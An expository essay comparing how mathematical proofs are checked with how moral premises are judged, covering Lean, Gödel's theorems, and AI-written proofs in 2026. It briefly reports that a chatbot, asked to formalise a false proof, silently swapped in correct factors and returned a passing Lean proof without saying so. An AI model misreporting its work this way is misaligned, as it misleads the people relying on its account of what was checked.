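# Checking proofs and accepting premises in mathematics and ethics

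## What are the two kinds of checking being compared?

People argue from premises to conclusions in both mathematics and ethics, and philosophers have compared the two since Plato, often unfavorably to ethics. A mathematician can support a theorem with a proof that any trained reader can check line by line, but someone who claims that a practice is wrong seems to have nothing similar to offer. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, quotes the philosopher James Rachels making this contrast: "In mathematics there are proofs", whereas moral facts are out of reach of such methods. But a proof shows only that a theorem follows from certain axioms, as Clarke-Doane also points out, and anyone can call some moral statements axioms and derive others from them. Rachels could answer that mathematical axioms have a standing that moral ones lack, and much of the dispute is about whether they do.

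### Two short arguments

Call an integer even if it is twice some integer. Bates College's *Lesson Three* (2012), a class handout, contains a proof from this definition that two even numbers always add up to an even number. Spread over four lines, with the standing of each line in brackets, it runs:

1. Let m and n be even, so that m = 2j and n = 2k for some integers j and k. (Supposition, unpacked by the definition of "even")
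2. Then m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). (Inference, by algebra)
3. The number j + k is an integer. (Premise: adding two integers always yields an integer)
4. So m + n is twice an integer, and therefore even. (Inference, from lines 2 and 3 and the definition)

The moral argument is shorter:

1. Causing needless suffering is wrong. (Premise, moral)
2. This practice causes needless suffering. (Premise, factual)
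3. So this practice is wrong. (Inference, from lines 1 and 2)

The supposition that opens the proof is not something a reader has to believe, since the proof covers whatever even numbers the reader cares to pick. The premise comes in line 3, and it is so familiar that the eye slides past it. Mathematicians call it the closure of the integers under addition. (The algebra in line 2 rests on a further premise, the distributive law, which hardly anybody writes down.)

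An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Both specimens are valid. Validity does not depend on whether the premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an absurd but valid example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. On the usual view, validity depends only on an argument's form. The moral argument has the form "everything that is F is G; x is F; so x is G", and a reader can confirm that this form is valid without having an opinion about suffering. Swapping the second and third lines makes the argument invalid: causing needless suffering is wrong, this practice is wrong, so this practice causes needless suffering. The same mistake would let someone conclude that the Earth is a basketball because basketballs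 are round and the Earth is round.

Proofs go wrong in equally mechanical ways. An annotated classroom proof, *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even*, points out that the first line needs two different letters, j and k. A student who writes m = 2j and n = 2j has covered only the case in which m and n are the same number. A checker can catch this mistake without knowing whether the theorem is true.

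Checking the moral argument takes more care than checking the proof in one respect, because ordinary words can obscure the argument's form. If "needless" means "serving no purpose that could justify it" in the first line but only "avoidable" in the second, the argument is invalid, since some avoidable suffering, such as that of marathon training, may serve such a purpose. "Even" cannot change meaning in this way because the definition fixes it. Logicians guard against such changes by formalisation, which means translating an argument from ordinary language into a formal one. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, can be used only after someone has done this translation.

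A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion is also true. Checking soundness therefore means checking both the form and the premises. If either check fails, the conclusion remains open, because the practice might still be wrong for a different reason. We can gather evidence about the factual premise, such as how much the practice hurts and whether a gentler one would achieve the same result, though "needless" also involves a judgement of what the suffering is worth. It is much less clear where to look for evidence about the moral premise.

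### Axioms, models and consistency

The closure premise needs support too. Every proof draws on earlier results, which rest on still earlier ones. The textbook section *Direct Proof* explains that mathematicians avoid going back forever by starting from axioms, which are facts they assume without proof. One class sheet, College of the Atlantic's *Direct Proofs & First Steps into Number Theory* (2023), takes closure as an axiom.

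An author can also start from more basic axioms, such as those of ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of Choice), the standard list of axioms about sets. They include the statements that two sets with the same elements are equal, that an infinite set exists, and that every set has a set of all its subsets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* describes how to build numbers from sets. Zero is the empty set, one is the set whose only element is zero, two is the set whose elements are zero and one, and so on. The integers are then built from pairs of these numbers. In this construction, closure is a theorem that can be proved. Whether a statement is an axiom or a theorem therefore depends on the theory a course uses.

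Nearly all of mathematics can be carried out within ZFC, so a mathematician who doubts a premise can almost always trace it back to ZFC's list of axioms. The tracing stops there because ZFC contains no deeper statements from which to prove them. Ethics has no list with this standing. Someone who asks why needless suffering is wrong may be given a deeper principle, such as that everybody's interests count, but another philosopher may start from a different principle or decline to go any deeper.

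Even without proving a premise, one can check whether it is consistent with the others. Statements are consistent if no contradiction follows from them, and this is usually shown by producing a model, a structure in which all of them are true. This is easy for the two premises of the moral argument. We can stipulate a world with a single practice that causes needless suffering and is wrong. Both premises are true there, so they are consistent. If we instead stipulate that the practice causes needless suffering but is not wrong, the factual premise is still true and the moral premise is false. Together, the two worlds show that the moral premise is independent of the factual one, meaning that the factual premise neither proves nor refutes it. Set theorists use the same method on a larger scale when they construct one model of ZFC in which a statement is true and another in which it is false.

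Models can also show how much a premise contributes. If we replace the integers with just −1, 0 and 1, closure fails because 1 + 1 is outside the collection. The "even" numbers, those that are twice a member of the collection, are now −2, 0 and 2. The theorem fails too, because 2 + 2 is 4, which is not twice any member. The proof therefore depends on closure, even though that premise is easy to overlook.

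Still, a model cannot show that premises are true. The rule that causing needless suffering is always permissible also has a model with only one practice. Requiring consistency rules out moral views that contradict themselves, but a great many views are consistent.

### The generator–verifier gap

Checking would matter less if it took as much work as producing an answer. The generator–verifier gap is the amount by which checking is easier. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a problem from a school mathematics contest of about 1960: factor 8,051 in five minutes, without a calculator. The slow method is to divide by each prime in turn, up to the square root, which is about 90. The first that works is 83, the twenty-third prime, so the search takes twenty-three divisions. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

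There was also a shortcut, because 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for such a trick, started dividing too late and missed the problem. For a contestant who saw the trick, the gap would have nearly disappeared, so its size depends on the methods the searcher knows as well as on the problem.

The gap becomes enormous with bigger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, whose factors take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find. This is only true of known methods, however, and methods improve. In the 1970s, factoring a certain 129-digit number was estimated to take 40 quadrillion years, but it was factored in 1994 using Pomerance's quadratic sieve algorithm. There is also no general proof that finding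 is harder than checking. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that although people usually believe verifying a proof is easier than generating one, this is formally an open question. It mentions P versus NP, which asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

Some tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does people any good. Moral premises are as easy to propose as diets, so a fair comparison is between the work of judging a premise and the work of finding a good one.

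The phrase is common in AI research, mostly as "generation-verification gap", and there it tends to measure accuracy, whereas the factoring example measures effort. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models answer each of several thousand mathematics problems 128 times and grade their own answers. The gap is how much the average score rises when only the well-graded answers count. If 40 per cent of all answers are right, but 55 per cent of the well-graded ones are, the gap is 15 points. For the smallest models it was zero or negative under nearly every method of grading. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which a gap exists when picking from several candidate answers succeeds more often than a single attempt does. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) invoke the gap to explain why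 reinforcement learning, which trains a program using rewards, works so well for refining language models. Their explanation is that training a program to judge answers well is easier than training one to produce good answers.

Song and colleagues could measure accuracy by counting correct answers because their problems had known solutions, but nobody has an answer key for ethical questions.

### Three claims about moral premises

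If people can check validity in both fields but cannot check moral premises, is checking an argument in ethics still easier than finding one? For an argument as short as the one about suffering, the gap in validity alone is very small, because writing three valid lines takes hardly longer than checking them. For the gap to matter, judging premises would also have to be easier than finding them. People who doubt that it is tend to conflate the claims that moral premises are disputed, that nobody can check them, and that judging them is as hard as finding them.

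A claim is disputed when people disagree about it, whether or not it can be checked. Two people may disagree about whether 8,051 is prime, and one multiplication will settle the matter. People can also agree without any check. Clarke-Doane knows of nobody who rejects the claim that burning babies for fun is wrong, apart from error theorists, who hold that all moral claims rest on a mistake, but wide agreement on a claim is not a procedure for testing it. Wei's essay blurs this distinction when it says that a task is verifiable only if, among other conditions, everyone agrees what good solutions are. That condition is sensible for choosing tasks on which to train an AI system, but in ethics it would mean that no disputed premise could pass a check, by definition.

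Whether anyone can check a premise depends on what procedures exist, which is a separate question from whether the premise is definitely true or false. Toner illustrates the difference with two examples in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Whether a certain reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. There is no single correct poem for a list of constraints, but a reader can quickly see whether a given poem fits the list. A moral premise might be definitely true or false even though no laboratory can test it. Checking also comes in degrees. A critic can often show that a premise conflicts with something else its defender believes. This is a test of the premise, but passing it does not make the premise true.

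The remaining claim, about difficulty, compares the work of finding an answer with the work of checking it, whether or not either ends in certainty. The sum of two 900-digit numbers can be checked conclusively, but checking it is no easier than computing it. There also seem to be cases where judging is easier than producing but no conclusive check exists. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts the gaps that AI researchers discuss into factual, computational and aesthetic ones, and illustrates the aesthetic kind with Shakespeare's prose, whose brilliance people recognise without being able to write it or even explain it. The paper concedes that nobody can measure that brilliance objectively, but judging it still looks far easier than producing it. If moral premises are similar, people could find them easier to judge than to discover, yet go on disputing them without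 a conclusive check. The trouble with the analogy is that a quick judgement may only be a careless one. A judgement about 83 × 97 can be tested by multiplying, but it is hard to say what could test a judgement about a moral premise.

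## What does a checked mathematical proof establish?

Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a few seconds and leaves nothing to argue about, but some research proofs run to hundreds of pages, and a wrong sign on page 40 can invalidate the theorem on page 200. In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), the number theorist Alex Kontorovich explains that this worry led him to proof assistants. He already used algebra software to check long calculations once and for all, and he wanted software that would do the same for the logic of a whole paper.

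### Statement, steps and kernel

The user of a proof assistant supplies a statement in the program's formal language and a proof of that statement. In Lean, the proof assistant that now has the largest following among research mathematicians, the theorem about even numbers from the previous section can look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ j, m = 2 * j) (hn : ∃ k, n = 2 * k) :
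    ∃ l, m + n = 2 * l := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Int.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state that if m is twice some integer j, and n is twice some integer k, then m + n is twice some integer l. The proof begins after the first "by". The two "obtain" lines unpack the suppositions and name j and k. The last line gives j + k as the required l and proves the equation by substituting for m and n and applying the distributive law, which Lean's library calls Int.mul_add. Hardly anybody writes this premise down on paper, but here it has to appear by name. The proof doesn't mention closure, because Lean defines addition on the integers as an operation that takes two integers and returns an integer, so j + k must be an integer. A student who wrote j for both numbers would get an error at the last line, because Lean keeps two numbers distinct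 even when they share a name.

Commands such as "obtain" and "rw" (for "rewrite") are tactics, small programs that fill in the low-level steps. They produce a formal proof in the strict sense, which Clarke-Doane's *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* defines as a finite sequence of sentences, ending with the proved statement, in which each sentence is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. Lean stores this equivalently as one nested expression. The kernel, a fairly small program at the centre of Lean, then accepts or rejects each step. Tactics can have bugs, and authors can be careless or dishonest, but a reader needs to trust only the kernel to catch their mistakes.

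The command `#print axioms even_add_even` lists every axiom the finished proof depends on, including those used by library results. Lean is based on type theory instead of set theory, so the list differs from ZFC's axioms. For most theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library, it contains at most three entries, one of which is a version of the axiom of choice. The command also reveals missing proofs. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof and fill it in later, but any theorem that depends on such a gap has an extra axiom, sorryAx, in its list.

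### Why searching has no limit

The kernel's work grows with the length of the proof. If every calculation is written out, a proof with twice as many steps takes roughly twice as long to check, however the author came by it. (A single line of Lean can hide an enormous calculation, so the number of lines on the screen is a poor guide.)

The search for a proof has no comparable limit. Suppose a program tries every string of symbols in turn. With an alphabet of fifty symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and each further symbol multiplies the number by fifty. There is also no general way to compute when the program can stop. If a computable formula gave, for any statement, the greatest length its shortest proof could have, a program could determine whether the statement has a proof by checking every string up to that length. But work that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published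 in 1936 implies that no program can do this for every statement of a theory as rich as ZFC, if the theory is consistent. So no such formula exists. Some short statements have only extremely long proofs, and if a statement has no proof, the search never ends.

This result concerns the worst case, and neither people nor AI systems search by trying every string. The figures that AI companies publish suggest a smaller gap. OpenAI said that one of its systems took about 88 hours to find a proof about the equations of fluid flow and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The ratio is only about five to one, but part of the 17 hours was spent writing the formal proof rather than checking it. OpenAI also said that each of ten results it released in August cost under $2,000 but, as Willison (2026) noticed, did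 not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

### Checking by expert readers

Most mathematicians have never used a proof assistant. They write for other mathematicians, who read the proof and decide whether to believe it. Clarke-Doane describes a proof in this everyday sense as an argument that convinces experts that a formal proof exists. The experts judge from the prose that somebody could write the formal proof, without seeing it themselves. For most serious theorems, it would be too long for anyone to take in.

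This kind of checking can take nearly as much effort as the original work. Kontorovich doubts that verifying a paper at the frontier of research is substantially easier than producing it. He imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one, and he would prefer ten papers a year with formal proofs. When papers have human authors, readers save effort by looking at how well a paper handles awkward cases, or whether its claims fit what they already know. These signs help little when every paper comes from the same machine.

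The review of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture showed how far careful reading can go. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. The proof, which Hales announced in 1998, consisted of some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years. Their chairman, Gábor Fejes Tóth, then reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal still published it in 2005.

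Hales wanted more than 99 per cent certainty, and by then he had started a project to write a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and one part of the check alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The referees' doubts were about a huge number of steps, none of them hard, which is the kind of work a kernel does well. Hales had reorganised the 1998 argument for the formal proof and corrected mistakes in it along the way. The formal proof therefore removed the doubt about the theorem, but it did not show that every page the referees had read was correct.

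The other famous case, a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, has gone less well. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c usually exceeds c. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. The conjecture says that significant exceptions are rare: for any power above 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted his proof in August 2012, in four papers of more than 500 pages that built a new theory. Few people could follow it. In March 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with him. They left convinced that one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, has a gap that no small repair can close. Mochizuki replied that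 they had treated as identical certain objects that his theory has to keep distinct. Few people changed their minds when a journal of his own institute published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision.

By the end of 2025 neither side had given way, though Mochizuki now supported translating the theory into Lean. A formal proof of the disputed corollary would settle the matter. Failure to produce one would settle less, since the translators might lack the skill or patience, but it might at least show exactly where the argument stops. Both sides accept the axioms of mathematics, but for years they have disagreed about whether an inference is valid, which is the part of an argument that is supposed to be checkable. Impasses of this sort therefore occur in mathematics as well as in ethics, though mathematics has a procedure for ending them,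 which the two sides have not yet managed to use.

### What a passed check leaves open

If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. Like any proof, it does not show that the axioms themselves are true. Clarke-Doane points out that if the rest of standard mathematics is consistent, it remains consistent when one adds the claim that the axiom of choice is false. A separate section discusses whether mathematicians can at least prove that their axioms are consistent.

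A kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement is the one the author intended. Kontorovich reprints a dialogue that the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagined in 2000, in which a mathematician asks a computer whether every sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains three of the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The computer answers yes, because d can be zero. The mathematician meant three different numbers but forgot to say so. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and someone who overlooks this convention can prove a theorem that looks interesting but means nothing.

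Such slips also occur outside imagined dialogues. In November 2025 Aristotle, a program made by Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for a problem of Paul Erdős, number 124 on a public list. The proof was correct, but mathematicians soon noticed that the list's wording made the problem much easier than the version Erdős and three colleagues had published in 1996. The harder version remained unsolved. Lean gives no warning of such a mistake, which leaves a theorem that is, in the words of noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, "true and off target". Only a person who reads the formal statement can catch it. That reader's task is much like deciding whether a formal symbol captures what "needless" means in an argument about suffering, although mathematical terms usually have definitions to check against.

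Kernels have had bugs too. Coq, an older proof assistant now called Rocq, has a public list of them. Versions up to 2014 contained a fast evaluator that confused some cases of a definition that had more than about 256. With a contrived definition, a user could get Coq to accept a proof of a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Nobody is likely to write such a definition by accident, so the bug cast little doubt on earlier theorems. The usual protection is to check the finished proof with a second kernel written by different people, because both kernels would need to contain the same mistake for a false theorem to pass.

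### AI-written proofs in 2026

Formal proofs used to be rare because writing them was, until very recently, "excruciatingly tedious", as Cook (2026) puts it in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. AI systems now do much of the tedious work, but they have also made checking more urgent because they produce proofs faster than experts can read them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published in February, OpenAI conceded that its model's attempts at ten research problems were hard to verify without expert review. By June, the best output had improved, but experts had to sift it from large amounts of garbage, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026).

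OpenAI released Lean proofs along with the text of its ten August results, and noze examined the files. None of the main files contained the placeholder "sorry" or an axiom that OpenAI had added, and the release listed only the three standard axioms. It also included what a user needs to recheck the proofs with an independent kernel. A Lean proof doesn't establish whether a result is new. Scientific American reported that a key step in one recent AI result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

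The proof about fluid flow followed on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, and offered both a written proof and a Lean version. Scientific American wrote that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness". That is true of the theorem if the formal statement is right, but it is doubtful for the 166 pages of prose.

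Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean proof and found that they do not match. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of its source than of the result, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the paper claims a stronger result than Lean checked. Elsewhere the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different route. To explain how this can happen, they gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without saying so and returned a proof that passed. An AI system that revises its translation until Lean accepts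 it will replace a faulty argument with a sound one, while the faulty one stays in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has said its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. The paper also argues that faithful translation is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. That argument concerns the worst case, with ambiguities that nobody could resolve, so a patient reader may still be able to compare one lemma with its translation, as the three of them did. But the comparison was slow, and it has to be done for every lemma that a later author wants to borrow from the written proof.

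The largest test came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and admitted that results without a formal proof might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated the argument of one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another fourteen to correct faults in citations, proofs and the statements of results. At the end of November, Infobae quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but some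 proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority of results, which nobody had yet verified in Lean.

These numbers do not give an error rate, because experts had read only some of the 722 manuscripts. Three withdrawals would be a very good record if they had read them all. Several also complained that they could not understand what they read. Mathematicians who believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct made the same complaint in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), where they said the proof had taught them very little. Much of what they want from a proof is an understanding of why the theorem is true, which a kernel does not provide.

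On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logical puzzles must take to solve. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the Lean proof is public and that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are in the group studying it, though the group stressed that its involvement does not certify the result. Another is a claimed proof, 1,147 pages long, that the theory physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it, so mathematicians outside the committee have not been able to check it.

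## Can mathematics prove that its own axioms are safe?

A theorem that Lean's kernel accepts is only as reliable as the axioms it is proved from, and one way axioms can fail is by contradicting each other. If they do, every statement can be proved. Suppose someone can prove both A and not-A, and let B be any other statement. From A it follows that at least one of A and B is true, and since not-A rules out the first, B must be true. The same argument proves not-B, so passing the check is no evidence that a statement is true. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction of this kind in Gottlob Frege's carefully written axioms for arithmetic.

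### Russell's letter

The German logician Gottlob Frege spent much of his career deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. He published the first volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic) in 1893. While the second was in press, Russell (1902) wrote in *BR to Gottlob Frege, 16 June 1902* that he agreed with Frege in all essentials but had met a difficulty on one point.

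Frege traced the difficulty to his Law V, an axiom about extensions. The extension of a concept is the collection of things that fall under it, so the extension of "is a teacup" is the collection of all teacups. According to Law V, two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Paradox* derives the contradiction in Frege's system, and in plain words the derivation runs:

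1. Let R be the concept "is the extension of a concept under which it does not itself fall". (Definition. The collection of all teacups falls under R, because it is not a teacup.)
2. Let r be the extension of R. (In Frege's system every concept has an extension)
3. Suppose that r falls under R. Then r is the extension of some concept f, and r does not fall under f. (Definition of R)
4. R and f have the same extension, so the same things fall under both. (Law V)
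5. So r does not fall under R, which contradicts the supposition. The supposition is therefore false, and r does not fall under R. (Inference, from lines 3 and 4)
6. But then r is the extension of a concept, namely R, under which it does not fall. So r does fall under R. (Definition of R)

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, which a reader can confirm without reading the rest of Frege's two volumes. Frege replied within a week that Law V was false, and he added an appendix to the second volume that begins "Hardly anything more unfortunate can befall a scientific writer". In it he proposed repairing the law by ignoring the extensions themselves when comparing what falls under two concepts. This failed too, because the revised law can hold only if there is at most one object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell’s Paradox*, and Frege's system has at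 least two, the truth values true and false.

Frege had used Law V to derive the principle that two concepts have the same number of instances exactly when their instances can pair off one to one. Later logicians found they could drop Law V, take this principle as an axiom instead, and still derive arithmetic.

Russell avoided the paradox by sorting things into levels, or types, so that a condition can apply only to things of a suitable lower level. Lean's type theory is a distant descendant of his. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo took a different approach, with axioms that grew into ZFC. Under these axioms, a condition can only pick out members of an existing set. Russell's argument then no longer produces a contradiction. It shows that for any set A, the members of A that are not members of themselves form a set that is not in A, so no set contains everything. Henri Poincaré complained that Zermelo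 had built a wall against troublemakers from outside without asking whether there were any within. Zermelo had blocked the known contradictions but had not proved that there were no others.

### Hilbert's plan

David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, wanted to prove that the axioms of mathematics were safe. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach, 2005) describes his 1921 proposal. Mathematicians would first write classical mathematics out in axiomatic systems, then prove those systems consistent by "finitary" methods, roughly counting, calculating and rearranging finite strings of symbols. The proofs could not rely on infinite sets, because the safety of using infinite sets was part of what they were meant to establish. Hilbert wanted to keep the infinite in mathematics and show that using it would not lead to contradictions.

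The plan is more feasible than it sounds, because a formal proof is a finite string of symbols even when its subject is infinite. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert’s Program and Infinity*, works through the easiest case. Suppose someone claims to have derived "0 is not equal to 0" in arithmetic, and the derivation involves the infinite only through one expression, "the least number with property A", where we can check whether any given number has A. (If no number has A, the expression may stand for any number.) If we replace the expression with 0 throughout, every line becomes a claim about particular numbers that we can settle by calculating. The axioms about the expression now include claims of the form "if t has A, then 0 has A". If they are all true, a false conclusion follows from true premises by valid steps, which is impossible.

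If one of the axioms is false, some number t has property A and 0 does not. We can then test the numbers up to t, find the least one that has A, and replace the expression with that number instead of 0. The axioms are now all true, so the same impossibility follows. Nobody can therefore have such a derivation, and the argument never requires searching through infinitely many numbers.

Real derivations may contain many such expressions, some nested inside others. A better guess for one can make the guess for another wrong, so the procedure has to backtrack. Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann worked out how to do this for arithmetic, and his procedure always stops. But proving this requires stronger assumptions than the procedure itself does, and in Zach's account, that proof reintroduces the infinite.

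### Gödel's second theorem

At a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930, Kurt Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem, that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a statement that can be neither proved nor refuted within the system. John von Neumann, who was in the audience and had been working on Hilbert's programme, wrote to him in November about a corollary concerning consistency, which Gödel had also found.

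The corollary is now called the second incompleteness theorem. It concerns formal systems, whose axioms a machine can recognise and whose proofs it can check. If such a system is consistent and contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sketches the proof.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as digits. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers, and "F is consistent" becomes the claim, written Con(F), that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. He also constructed an arithmetical sentence G for which one can prove in F that G is true if and only if no number codes a proof of G.

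Suppose G had a proof in F. That proof could be checked by a calculation inside F, so F would also contain a proof that G has a proof. But the statement that G has a proof is equivalent to not-G, so F would contain proofs of both G and not-G. Hence if F is consistent, G has no proof in F. This is an elementary argument about finite strings, and F contains enough arithmetic to reproduce it, so F contains a proof that Con(F) implies G. If F also contained a proof of Con(F), it would contain a proof of G. Therefore, if F is consistent, Con(F) has no proof in F.

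The theorem does not apply to the arithmetic of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which is too weak, or to the standard elementary theories of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry, which Alfred Tarski showed to be complete. The result also depends on how Con(F) is worded. J. Barkley Rosser devised a definition under which something counts as a proof only if no proof of the opposite statement has a smaller code number. In a consistent system, exactly the same statements are provable under this definition as under the usual one, yet the "consistency" of F, worded in Rosser's way, is provable in F. The theorem therefore requires a definition of provability that meets further conditions. For example, it must be provable in F that applying a rule of inference to provable statements yields another provable statement.

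A system's inability to prove its own consistency is no great loss in itself. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would reassure nobody. Hilbert had hoped for a more valuable proof, one that used a small and trustworthy part of mathematics to show that all of it is safe. If the whole of F cannot prove Con(F), no part of F can either, and logicians generally agree that Hilbert's finitary methods are part of ordinary arithmetic.

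### Proofs from outside

Gödel's theorem leaves room for proofs of F's consistency that use something outside F. The most common are relative consistency proofs, which show that one theory is consistent if another is. The usual method is to translate the first theory into the second so that every theorem of the first becomes a theorem of the second. A contradiction in the first would then become a contradiction in the second. For example, when mathematicians build the whole numbers out of sets, they show that arithmetic is consistent if set theory is. Checking the translation takes only elementary reasoning, but how much the result reassures us depends on how much we trust the second theory.

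The most famous consistency proof from outside is Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers from 0 upwards. These axioms include induction: if 0 has a property, and the number after any number with that property also has it, then all numbers have it. Gentzen gave every proof in Peano arithmetic a weight and showed that any proof of a contradiction could be turned into another with a smaller weight. If the weights cannot go on falling forever, no proof of a contradiction exists.

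Every decreasing sequence of whole numbers ends, but whole numbers are too simple to serve as these weights. Pairs of whole numbers give a richer ordering if they are sorted like words in a dictionary, by the first number and then, in a tie, by the second. A descent can go from (2, 0) to (1, 11), or to (1, 1,000,000), because the second number can rise by any amount when the first one drops. But the first number can drop only finitely many times, and between drops the second can only fall, so every descent ends. Logicians measure such orderings with infinite numbers called ordinals. The ordinal of the whole numbers is ω, that of pairs is ω² and that of triples is ω³. Gentzen needed an ordering whose ordinal is ε₀, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

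Gentzen had to assume that no descent in this ordering goes on forever, and by Gödel's theorem nobody can prove that from the Peano axioms. Whether this is progress depends on the doubts one started with. Peano arithmetic allows induction on properties of any complexity, including some that involve a search through all numbers. Gentzen needed induction only on properties that one can check by calculation, but along a far longer ordering, so neither assumption includes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his principle is acceptable even to constructivists, who may well distrust full set theory, but the proof will not reassure someone who distrusts induction itself.

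Most mathematicians would give a shorter argument that the Peano axioms are consistent: they are true of the whole numbers, and no contradiction can be true of anything. This is a valid proof in ZFC. Nobody has a proof comparable to Gentzen's for ZFC itself. Its consistency does follow from the existence of a "strongly inaccessible" cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC does not prove there is one, but this stronger assumption is unlikely to reassure someone who worries about ZFC.

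### Looking for a contradiction

A contradiction is an extreme case of the generator–verifier gap. Russell's takes only a few lines to write out, and if anybody derived 0 = 1 from Lean's three standard axioms, anyone else could rerun the proof. But nobody can establish the absence of a contradiction by searching, because there are always longer proofs to try. Programs can help search for contradictions, and one found a contradiction in the axioms that Gödel himself wrote down for an argument that God exists.

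Set theorists have also found a contradiction in an axiom of their own. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed what seemed a natural end to a series of ever stronger axioms about infinite sets. It states that every set can be assigned a set so that whatever is true of the original sets is true of the assigned ones, and at least one set is assigned a set other than itself. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen derived a contradiction from it. His proof also uses the axiom of choice, and set theorists have tried for decades without success to avoid using it. So Kunen showed only that one cannot accept Reinhardt's axiom together with choice and the rest of ZFC, which does not determine which to give up. Mathematicians kept choice, which they use throughout mathematics, and gave up Reinhardt's axiom, which was new and which few of them needed.

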